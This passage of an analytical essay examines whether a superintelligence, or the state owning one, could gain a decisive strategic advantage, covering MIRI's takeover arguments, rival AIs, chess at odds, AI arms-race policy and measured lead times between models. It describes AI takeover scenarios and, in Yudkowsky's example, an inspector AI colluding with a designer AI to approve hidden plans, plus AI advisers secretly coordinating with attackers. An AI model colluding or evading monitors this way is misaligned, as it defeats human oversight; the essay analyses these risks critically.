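A writer may leave out the opponent if it makes no difference who the opponent is. To state this precisely, let w be a possible world, specified by its date, its defences and the AI's rivals, and let R(w) be the capability that an AI would need to dominate it. An AI of capability c has a decisive strategic advantage in w if c > R(w). It has one whatever the world is like only if

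c > R(w) for every plausible world w,

or, in other words, if its capability exceeds the highest requirement across all the plausible worlds. Treating capability as a single number is a simplification, but it makes the structure of the argument clear. If the condition holds, naming the opponent adds nothing. If even one plausible world has a higher requirement, we cannot infer the advantage from the capability alone.

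The claim that one level of capability would be enough in every world is much stronger than the claim that each world has some level that would be enough. The weaker claim is presumably true, because any particular world's defences are finite, but it does not imply the stronger one. Similarly, every whole number has a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. The phrase "a sufficiently capable AI" fits both claims, so a reader who accepts the weaker one may think they have accepted the stronger one.

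There is also no level of capability above which every AI could dominate the world whatever anyone else did, unless we exclude worlds that contain two such AIs. Each of the two would be able to dominate the other, which is impossible.

A defender of the short form therefore has to argue either that the first superintelligence will prevent others from appearing, which the argument from speed supports, or that the others will be no help to us, which the argument from bargaining supports.

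A defender of the argument can also claim only that the AI would probably be able to take over. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI would need a capability of 10 to take over in the most likely world, 40 in a better defended one and 200 in the best defended one, and that these worlds have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent. An AI with a capability of 50 would then have a 90 per cent chance of being able to take over. The inference from its capability to its advantage is still invalid, but anyone deciding whether to build it should be almost as worried as if it were valid. MIRI's writers often seem to mean something like this. Read this way, the short form reasonably summarises a judgement about which worlds are likely, but leaves that judgement unstated.

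### Two hundred years a week

*The Problem* makes the most detailed published case for a very large c. In it, MIRI asks the reader to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times normal human speed. Every week they would do as much thinking as ordinary scientists do in about two hundred years. MIRI expects such a nation to beat the rest of the world because it would have far better technology.

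Thinking is only part of inventing, as MIRI acknowledges. A car that is a hundred times faster does not make a shopping trip a hundred times shorter, because much of the time goes on traffic and on walking round the shop. The effect is easy to calculate. If a share s of the work cannot go any faster, and everything else goes ten thousand times faster, then the whole process speeds up by a factor of

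1 / (s + (1 − s)/10,000).

If 1 per cent of the work consists of physical tests that nobody can speed up, progress is about 99 times faster, and the nation makes nearly two years of progress a week. If the share is 10 per cent, progress is only about ten times faster. The result therefore depends much more on the share of tests than on how fast the scientists think.

MIRI replies that fast thinkers would need fewer tests. Programmers at Google try several designs a day because each test is quick and inexpensive, while space probe designers plan carefully and simulate as much as they can because each launch is expensive. To a mind running at ten thousand times our speed, every test would seem slow, so it would plan everything as carefully as engineers plan a space probe. It would also prefer to work with very small machines or engineered microbes, because experiments on them run quickly. This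 is plausible, though it is hard to know how far planning can replace experiment in a field where the theory is poor.

Even an AI only ten times as fast as unaided humans would soon overwhelm them, because it would make a decade of progress each year, but speed alone would give it no advantage over an equally fast rival AI. The example of the fast nation is therefore good evidence about a contest between an AI and unaided humans. It hardly bears on a contest between AIs, unless one of them has time to act before the other starts.

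MIRI adds that a superintelligence could prepare many attacks at once and would need only one to work. With fifty independent attempts, each with a 5 per cent chance, at least one would succeed about 92 per cent of the time. But the attempts might not be independent, because a failed one could alert the defenders to the rest. *AGI Ruin* says that humans trying to use an AI to burn all the GPUs would not get a thousand failed tries "because people will notice". The same applies to an AI acting on its own, unless it can keep its failures secret or launch every attempt on the same day.

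### Rivals that bargain with each other

Several superintelligences might reach an agreement instead of fighting. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagined twenty of them with different goals, sharing a world with humanity, and thought the obvious outcome was that they would cooperate with each other but not with humans. They could reason reliably about each other's code, which humans could not do, and so work out which promises the others would keep.

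Yudkowsky illustrated this with an attempt to use one AI as a check on another. One AI designs tiny machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. The other inspects the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any inspector that approves its designs, and the inspector verifies the commitment and approves them. For readers who doubt that such commitments are possible, he offered a simpler version, in which the designer's plans contain hidden code for a new superintelligence that will visibly divide the universe between the two AIs.

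If he was right, several equally matched AIs could protect themselves from each other while leaving people unprotected. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a reply to Yudkowsky's list, uses cats as an example of such exclusion. Cats benefit from humans, who feed and stroke them and often pay for their medical care. But humans also cooperate to spay cats, and cats have nothing like human skill at cooperation, so they have no obvious way to influence that decision.

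The agreement is less certain than Yudkowsky suggested. Millidge (2026) argues that several AI powers are more likely than one, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build and the gaps between competitors are narrow. On this account, coalitions would form against any power that threatened to dominate the rest, and they might include humans.

Suppose two AIs and humanity are matched so that any two of them can defeat the third. The AIs agree to take half the world each. Humanity can then offer one of them 70 per cent in return for an alliance and keep 30 per cent itself. The other AI can respond by offering it 80 per cent. Whatever the parties agree, whoever loses out can offer one of the winners a better deal, so their relative strength does not guarantee that the AIs will combine against humanity.

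Yudkowsky's argument therefore depends on AIs being able to make binding promises, which would let them stop the bidding and keep to their agreement. People might be able to do the same if they had AIs they could trust to check commitments, but they would already need to have solved much of the alignment problem. They would also need something to offer. MIRI points out in *The Problem* that trade benefits a weaker party only as long as the stronger one does not gain more by taking what it wants. For example, people stopped keeping most of their horses once they had cars. The case for exclusion is thus weakest while AIs depend on power stations and chip factories that humans run, and it gets stronger as that dependence ends.

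Yudkowsky also had to assume that none of the twenty AIs cared about people. If one did, and received an equal share in the settlement, a twentieth of the world's resources might be more than enough to keep humanity alive and comfortable. He thought alignment was so difficult that we should not expect even one such AI. He may be right, but his answer to the problem of rivals then depends on his view of their goals, whereas Bostrom had argued separately about rivals and about goals.

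People might die even without an agreement between the AIs. Soares said in an interview with Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". This would be true whether the AIs were at war or at peace with each other. It is the best reason for leaving rival AIs out of the argument, since extinction would then require only that humans could not restrain AIs as a group. But the conclusion no longer concerns a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, because no one would need to dominate the world.

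### Chess with a piece missing

In *The Problem*, MIRI compares humanity to a chess player facing Stockfish, the top chess program. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said such programs easily beat any human even on a laptop and asked his audience to think of the world as a larger chessboard. But chess players normally start with equal forces, whereas humanity would start with nearly all the world's weapons, factories and computers. A closer comparison is chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one of its pieces.

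*Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on training chess engines, reports that before 2023 even the top engines could not consistently beat players with an international rating above 2000 when the engine started without a knight, a rook or its queen. Someone rated 2000 is a strong amateur, far below grandmaster level. The engines struggled with these handicaps even though they had been better than any human at ordinary chess for well over a decade.

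The developers of Leela Chess Zero then considerably improved its play at odds. They trained separate networks for playing without a knight and without a queen, and added a setting that accounts for the opponent's weakness. The search method introduced in the paper added another 150 rating points against humans online, enough to raise a player's expected score against the same opponent from 50 to about 70 per cent. Skill can therefore offset a large disadvantage in resources, as MIRI's argument requires.

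However, this was a specialized skill. Examining more positions before each move improves the engine's play at odds, but only up to about 20,000 positions when it starts without a knight, 10,000 without a rook and 800 without its queen. Beyond that, it begins to play like an ordinary engine, which is weaker at odds. This is probably because an ordinary engine looks for the best move against perfect replies. When an engine is a queen down, every move loses against perfect replies, so it needs to find moves that people tend to answer badly. This works because the opponents are human, whereas a player who starts without a queen will lose to another strong engine almost every time.

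Chess also differs from the real world in ways that favour the human. An AI could acquire new pieces during the game by earning money and recruiting people, and the other side might not know that the game had begun. Chess players also know all the rules. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky conceded that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at a game as simple as noughts and crosses, but he expected it to win in domains that people understand poorly, such as the human mind. He gave the example of someone from the thirteenth century who sees the complete design of an air conditioner and still doesn't understand why cold air comes out.

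Other features of chess favour the machine. It has only one opponent, and nobody can join the other side or switch it off. The rules also forbid the human to consult an engine. Even the best odds player in the world would have almost no chance against a strong amateur who was a queen ahead and could consult an ordinary engine.

### Intelligence, power and people's own tools

Some critics of the short form think that humans will have AIs of their own to consult. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) made this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They doubted that an AI pursuing long-term goals would have much of an advantage over people using AIs for short, well-defined tasks. They thought that greater ability to process information brings diminishing returns over longer periods, because the world is too unpredictable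 for anyone to plan far ahead.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor separated intelligence from power, by which they meant the ability to change one's environment. Modern humans have vastly more power than our distant ancestors did, with nearly the same brains, because we have better knowledge and tools. On this view, AI is one of those tools, and it makes little sense to compare it with unaided humans.

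One reply had already come from Karnofsky, who thought AIs could overpower civilisation especially easily if the AIs people were using for help were secretly coordinating with the attackers. People could then be worse off with AI help than without it, as a chess player would be with an engine that suggests losing moves. The critics can therefore count AI tools on the human side only if the tools are reliable, which people may find hard to check in the cases that matter most.

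Yudkowsky replied that people can safely use only weak tools. He argued in *AGI Ruin* that if humans can fully understand an AI's plan before they act on it, the AI is much weaker than they are in that domain. They must either limit themselves to plans they can check or trust plans they cannot. An AI acting on its own does not face this choice. This handicap may not be decisive, because defenders can often test a plan without fully understanding it. For example, an engineer can confirm that a repair blocks a known attack even if she could not have invented the repair.

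An AI could also deal with unpredictability the way Cortés did. He did not foresee the fall of the Aztec empire in detail, but won one advantage after another and adapted as he went. The critics are right that an AI should not be compared with unaided humans. But they have not shown that humans with tools would win, only that the result depends on how good and trustworthy the tools are.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) takes the separation of intelligence from power further. It describes an AI's effective power as a function of its cognitive capabilities, its autonomy, the resources it can use, the authority people delegate to it, its coordination with others, and the institutions and controls around it. The paper does not specify the function or measure these factors, so it provides a list of things to investigate but no evidence that an AI would lack them.

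Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between task capability and strategic competence is more useful here. Task capability is the ability to solve problems such as proving a theorem or writing a program. Strategic competence is the ability to act effectively when other agents respond, which involves anticipating what they will do, allocating resources and changing the plan when it meets resistance. An AI could be the best mathematician in the world and still misjudge how a frightened government would react to it. They conclude that anyone who describes an AI overcoming such resistance has to explain why it would have strategic competence.

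MIRI could reply that strategy is one more problem for a general intelligence to solve, and that AIs quickly surpassed humans at chess and Go, where the opponent responds. These games are relevant evidence, but their rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and an AI can practise against itself millions of times. Nobody can rehearse a conflict with a nuclear power this way. MIRI also bases its expectation on hundreds of benchmarks, most of which have no opponent.

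The difficulty of proving a theorem doesn't depend on how capable other mathematicians are, but the difficulty of deceiving people depends on what they know and who advises them. A plan that would deceive one country's officials may fail against officials who have read about similar plans, and is more likely to fail if another AI is advising them. Even if an AI scored perfectly on every test of task capability, it would still be uncertain how it would fare against such opponents.

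## 2024 to 2026: superintelligence as the prize in a race between states

Bostrom expected that governments would seize, steal or destroy promising projects if they saw superintelligence coming, and he described this as a danger. From 2024, some influential Americans started from a similar premise but argued that if the first country to build superintelligence can dominate all the others, the United States has to build it before China does. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration's 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

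Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the reasoning behind this policy before criticising it. It has four premises: AGI is feasible soon; a state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage; every nation's security depends on which state that is; and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They quoted Bostrom's definition to explain the second premise, and pointed out that without this premise there would be no point at which a state had won the race for good. Countries also compete over economic output, but nobody wins that competition permanently, and a country that falls behind can catch up later.

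### Decades of military research in a few years

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. A country that falls behind in one military technology, such as stealth or hypersonic missiles, can usually make up for it elsewhere. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence was different because it would speed up all military research at once. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than ten years.

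Aschenbrenner's main example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He concluded that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

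The figures are roughly consistent. If a century of progress takes a decade, each year brings ten years of progress at the old pace, so a lead of two or three years equals 20 or 30 years at that pace. A one-year lead equals only ten, unless progress is faster still. Shulman and Armstrong reasoned the same way in 2011.

The Gulf War is good evidence that better technology can defeat a larger army. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition did not try to govern the country afterwards, let alone the world. Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would probably let its owner destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they could be used. He suggested that better sensors could find the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could sabotage missile launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

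On its own, Aschenbrenner's slogan that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't" suggests that having superintelligence is enough to dominate countries without it. It doesn't apply to two countries that both have it. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, he described everyone racing to build superintelligence, with a limited period before the leader pulled away for good. During this period, the leader's rivals would have a strong incentive to disable its computers before it could use them to develop a missile shield or drone swarms. On this account, the leader gains the advantage some time after it builds superintelligence, and only if its rivals fail to stop it.

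He also wanted a long lead for safety. A lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let a country spend six months checking that its AI was under control. Once the United States was certain to win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere with it if China accepted safety rules.

### Strategic monopoly

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguished two kinds of military advantage that AI might bring. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries in most conflicts but would still have to respect their nuclear weapons. It might, for example, have a cyberweapon that could destroy another country's critical infrastructure without warning. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also have overcome nuclear deterrence and could do what it liked with its rivals. Only a strategic monopoly is close to the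 complete world domination Bostrom described, and a country could have subnuclear dominance for decades without ever reaching that point.

"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) likened a country with "sole possession" of superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. The word "sole" keeps the idea that the advantage is relative to rivals. The conquest is a less helpful example, because most of Cortés's army were local allies and the Aztecs had nothing like a nuclear deterrent.

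Hendrycks and colleagues opposed a race for this monopoly because they expected other states to sabotage any project that came close to it. A rival would have reason to do so whether or not the leading state kept control of its AI, since an uncontrolled AI would endanger everybody and a controlled one could be used to threaten the rival's survival. The rival could secretly interfere with the AI's training, launch an open cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. In their TIME article *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they called a nation on the brink of superintelligence a national security emergency for its rivals.

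"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) described a stand-off in which no state would dare to bid for an AI monopoly because its rivals would cripple the project. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. The paper argued that the AI superpowers were already in this position, but that keeping it stable would require clear warnings about what would provoke an attack, openness about data centres, and building those centres far from cities.

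The historical evidence that Hendrycks and colleagues cited is mixed. They pointed to Bertrand Russell's proposal for preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union and to American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. These cases show that serious people consider such attacks when a rival is about to gain power. But the United States carried out neither attack, and both rivals got their weapons. The stakes were also lower than those Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind, because a rival's first nuclear weapons would not have given it a monopoly.

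### Three definitions

Critics of racing often accepted for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, then asked what else would have to be true. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examined a decisive military advantage over states without superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) used a broader definition from forthcoming work by Coates.

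| Source | What the holder can do | What remains of the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Dominate the world completely | The holder must be able to overcome everyone else, whoever they are |
| Katzke and Futerman | Defeat states without superintelligence, in spite of their nuclear weapons | The definition specifies the opponents but leaves out states with a superintelligence of their own |
| Patell and Guest | Secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and keep this position indefinitely | The holder must also be able to hold off future rivals |

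The military definition is the easiest to meet. If the United States and China both had superintelligence, both could have a decisive military advantage over Brazil even if neither had one over the other. Later in the paper, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the AI would need an advantage over all other leading AI systems and over every plausible coalition of armies and AIs. Their conclusions about a race depend on this stricter standard.

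A state could meet the military definition but not the one in *Demonstrating Restraint* if it could win every war but depended on other countries for food or chips, or if it lost its lead after five years. *Demonstrating Restraint* requires the position to last. Even if the United States had been strong enough to dominate the world in 1948, during its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, it would not have met this definition unless it could also have stopped everyone else from building bombs. Bostrom's definition requires only that a state be able to take over, though a state that did so could presumably try to make its position permanent.

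### Surviving retaliation

Nuclear weapons are the hardest test for any claim to a decisive advantage over a great power. Katzke and Futerman point out that the United States might eventually win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city in the process. An attacker must therefore destroy or block so many of its opponent's weapons that the opponent can no longer credibly threaten to retaliate. Patell and Guest state the condition in terms of expected harm, which the attacker must reduce below an unacceptable level.

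One of Aschenbrenner's own examples illustrates how demanding this is. He cited an Iranian attack on Israel with 300 missiles, of which the defenders reportedly intercepted 99 per cent. That is an impressive result against ordinary explosives. If the missiles had carried nuclear warheads, the remaining 1 per cent would have been three nuclear explosions. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all 300, assuming that each interception succeeds or fails independently, a defence would need to stop each missile with probability p, where

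p^300 = 0.9, which gives p ≈ 0.99965.

The defence could miss only about one missile in 2,850, instead of one in 100. The attacker would do better to destroy most of the missiles before launch, as Aschenbrenner suggested, but it would need similar confidence that it had found nearly all of them. It would also have to rely on a system untested in a real nuclear attack.

The political scientist James Fearon wrote an essay on nuclear deterrence for the research institute RAND's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). According to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find submarines or build a perfect missile shield, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures.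 Rendall and colleagues add that AI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects. Coates also concludes that being the only one with powerful AI would probably not bring a decisive strategic advantage, because so many technical conditions would have to hold at once.

Rendall and colleagues mention an objection to all such arguments. If a superintelligence is as far above us as we are above gorillas, then our speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power is like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This is an equally good reason to doubt that submarines will stay hidden and that a superintelligence could find them, since gorillas could not predict the limits of human abilities either. And if the state with the submarines also had a superintelligence, both sides would be beyond our understanding.

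### Rivals slightly behind

Katzke and Futerman wrote that "advantage is necessarily relative." If superintelligence improved a country's forces only gradually, other states would build their own and stay roughly level. They therefore concluded that superintelligence could give the first country a decisive advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid or sudden increase in military power. They acknowledged that a leader might pull ahead gradually if nobody interfered. But the states falling behind would notice and have time to spy on the project or attack it, and the technology would probably spread across borders in the meantime.

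Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a similar point by imagining AI progress as a series of capability levels. A very advanced AI might be able to dominate a rival with today's AI but not a rival only slightly behind it. In their example, to dominate its competitors, a state may need to be at level 30 while they are at level 15. Supporters of racing seem to assume that, at some level, a lead of even one level is enough.

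Suppose that a leader needs to be D levels ahead, that AI advances by r levels a month and that the leader is L months ahead. It then has a decisive advantage only if

r × L ≥ D.

If D is 15, the leader needs a lead of fifteen months when AI advances one level a month, but only three months when it advances five levels a month.

The best answer for supporters of racing is that even if a small difference in capability is not decisive, a small difference in time may soon become a large difference in capability, just as the gap between Bostrom's cyclists grows once the leader starts downhill. Aschenbrenner thought that in a rapid intelligence explosion, a few months could separate AI roughly as capable as people from AI far more capable. The first superintelligences might then be enough for a decisive advantage even before they were widely used, because they could hack and shut down the armed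 forces of countries without superintelligence.

If growth is that fast, trailing by only a short time doesn't protect the follower. But the leader still needs to act before the follower goes through the same explosion, and some actions take much longer than others. Software can attack a network within hours, whereas finding submarines may require new sensors across whole oceans. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss work on earlier technologies by Ding and Dafoe, who thought it rather unlikely that countries could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. If military strength depends on large numbers of drones and other weapons, slow progress in robotics could hold the leader back.

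Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum replied differently to the argument from an intelligence explosion. They argued that a state has a decisive strategic advantage only if it controls its AI, and that the faster the AI improves, the more likely the state is to lose control. They are right that this should make governments less keen to race. But it does not show that nobody would have the advantage, since the AI itself might, and a race between two states could then end in the takeover Bostrom had warned about.

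### Stolen models

A follower can also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cited a scale of five security levels, the highest of which can withstand a major operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three, and reaching level four or five would take much more than a few months of quick fixes. A competitor can also close part of the gap without breaking in, by training its own model on the answers that the leader's model gives to paying customers.

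Aschenbrenner agreed that theft could eliminate the American lead. He wrote in *Situational Awareness* that China could easily infiltrate American laboratories and that somebody could explain the key algorithms in a one-hour call. If China stole an AI that could do AI research, it could start its own intelligence explosion, and might finish first if it took fewer precautions. His claim of a decisive advantage therefore depends on better security, which he urged the United States to introduce quickly.

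How much a thief gains depends on how recent the stolen model is. If the leader advances five levels a month, a month-old copy is five levels behind, far less than the 15 in the example. A thief who stole a new copy every two months would never fall 15 levels behind. But the thief also needs enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it. A leader with ten times as many chips may pull ahead again even if both start with the same model.

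Katzke and Futerman argued that good security would create a different problem, because rivals who cannot keep up by stealing the technology may decide that they have to attack. They also argued that secrecy would slow the project, since strict surveillance could put off talented researchers, and that gathering the work in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single strike.

### How belief in the advantage could start a war

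A rival that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage has to attack before the project is finished, because by assumption it will be too late afterwards. Katzke and Futerman thought a nuclear-armed state might judge a limited attack on data centres or chip factories less risky than waiting. The state could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope that the United States would not respond with a full nuclear strike.

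Suppose a state values keeping its independence at 100 and being dominated by its rival at 0. It values an attack now, with all the risks of escalation, at 40. If q is the probability that the rival's project will lead to domination, waiting is worth

100 × (1 − q),

and the state attacks if q is above 60 per cent. A government that thinks superintelligence brings the advantage automatically may put q at 90 per cent and attack. A government that expects to be six months behind, with its submarines still safe, may put q at 10 per cent and wait. The rival's AI could be exactly the same in both cases.

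The belief can therefore cause a war even if it is false, and *Demonstrating Restraint* starts from this point. Patell and Guest list three things an adversary may doubt: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten the adversary's survival. If the adversary assigns these claims probabilities of 70, 60 and 50 per cent, each conditional on the ones before it, then q is only 21 per cent. The adversary may also expect any American advantage to be temporary.

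Someone who thinks the advantage is automatic has no reason for the first doubt, and little reason for the second once an American project is clearly ahead. That leaves the third doubt, which is about intentions, and those are difficult to prove. Patell and Guest note that a state planning to dominate the world could promise restraint until it was strong enough to break its promise. Even an honest promise might not last, because governments change and power may change the people who hold it. The United States could make its promise more credible by giving up some of the means to threaten others, but the technology for doing this is largely speculative.

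Public statements can make an adversary more suspicious. Katzke and Futerman quoted a call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A private company's project can also look like a government's. Patell and Guest report that after DeepMind's AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers connected the company's abilities with American state power.

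Experts disagree about how likely such an attack is. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage may not work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

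In a war game cited by Katzke and Futerman, players who fell behind in a race to very powerful AI regularly turned to military conflict. This is weak evidence about how real governments would act, because they would be far less certain than the game's designers about what the AI could do.

MAIM depends on the same belief. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum pointed out that MAIM deters a state only if the state expects others to attack, and that others will attack only if they think its AI is either extremely dangerous or likely to bring a decisive advantage. Persuading governments of this may make them more cautious, but it may also lead them to race in secret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubted that deterrence could last, because developers will need fewer large data centres as algorithms and chips improve, which will leave less to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*,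 a reply to Hendrycks and his co-authors, proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war, which it treats as part of the danger.

### What winning is worth

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argued that a treaty to avoid the race would be unstable. When the superpowers agreed to reduce their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, he argued, a country that cheated could come to dominate the others.

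Katzke and Futerman replied that this overestimates the value of winning. A state that races alone may provoke a war or lose control of its AI. Even if it avoids both, the small group of officials or company executives controlling the AI would have a decisive advantage over their own country. As Grace observed in 2014, a state is not a single strategic unit, so an American victory might not benefit American democracy.

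They therefore modelled the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. Holding back is better if

10p > 2p + (1 − p),

which means that p is above one in nine. With these payoffs, a state that is only 12 per cent confident in its rival should still hold back, so verification could be far from perfect.

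The result depends heavily on the payoffs chosen. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum began with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better whatever the other side does. Because they considered a decisive advantage doubtful, they then lowered the payoff from racing alone to equal the payoff when both hold back, and concluded that racing was no longer the dominant strategy. But in their revised table, racing is still better if the rival races and equally good if it doesn't, so a state with any doubt about its rival should still race. Their conclusion holds only if holding back makes the rival less likely to race, as they also argue, or if victory is worth less than they estimated.

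Nobody can measure these payoffs, but they clearly depend on how much power superintelligence would give whoever built it first. If it brought a safe and certain victory, racing would look attractive to a government that cared only about its own power. But enough power to make victory certain would also give rivals their strongest reason to attack and make a loss of control as harmful as possible. A government therefore has to take that power into account when estimating the risks as well as the prize.

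### The debate in late 2026

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, from October 2026, raises as a key issue whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, but does not claim to settle it. Rendall and colleagues argue that a race would be a mistake either way because the United States could lose it, start a war or lose control of superintelligence. They write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace the present system of independent powers with a hierarchy, but that an uncontrolled superintelligence might end up at the top. Two of the three authors also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the agreement between the papers is not independent support.

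Rendall and colleagues also doubt that two states are racing yet. They find little public evidence that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, although President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has allowed some exports of Nvidia's advanced H200 chips to China. Governments could hide a serious effort, so the lack of public evidence doesn't rule one out. If China is not racing, American talk of a decisive prize might persuade it to start.

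In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new weapons, so that it can avoid disaster however the technology develops. They recommend neither winning the race nor slowing it down.

In September 2026 RAND published a strategy called Freedom of Action. Chessen (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Secure Geopolitical Advantage*, compares seven typical strategies, including a moratorium, deterrence and acceleration, and argues that each relies on unresolved assumptions. A government that commits too early or too late loses options. Chessen still wants the United States to gain an advantage over its rivals, but a country can have a geopolitical advantage without being able to dominate anyone. Unlike a race for world domination,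 this aim makes sense even if superintelligence never brings a decisive strategic advantage.

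## What is lost when rivals and defences are left out

Anyone who thinks that a sufficiently capable AI would win against any opposition has no reason to ask how far ahead of its rivals the AI is, who else has similar technology, how good the defences are or when the AI would choose to act. On the relative reading, these factors determine whether the AI has a decisive strategic advantage. By late 2026 researchers had measured some of them, at least roughly.

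### Leads of a few months

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and the second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and mid-2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

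The seven-week figure is for individual models. Companies may stay in front for longer, because a company that overtakes its own model keeps the lead. But the margins at the top are small. In the underlying scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.3 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.0, and the range of uncertainty around each score was more than ten points wide, so nobody could tell from these figures which model was better.

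The lead over more distant followers is easier to measure. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so the delay before one matches the best closed models, whose developers control access, indicates how long the leading companies can keep a capability from everyone else. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings, put the delay at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

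Two government bodies made their own measurements in July 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated computer networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) focused on one model from the Chinese company Z.ai in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

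| Source | What it tested | How far open-weight models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months (GLM-5.2), 5 months (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months (GLM-5.2) |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months (GLM-5.2) |
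| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months (GLM-5.3) |

AISI summarised its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. That slightly overstates how well DeepSeek's V4-Pro did. In the network attack, it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the best even when new. Epoch's later cyber estimate is at the top of AISI's range, but the two used different tests, so it doesn't establish that the gap has widened again. AISI had warned that its result didn't show whether open-weight models would match the most recent advances, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

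### What such a lead is worth

To convert a lead in time into a ratio of capability, we need to know how fast capability grows. If it doubles every T months, a project that is L months ahead is

2^(L/T)

times as capable as its follower. One measure that grows by doubling is the time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model can complete. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI's score rose by a little over eight points in eight and a half months, which implies a doubling about every five months. The middle column below assumes a slightly faster pace of four months.

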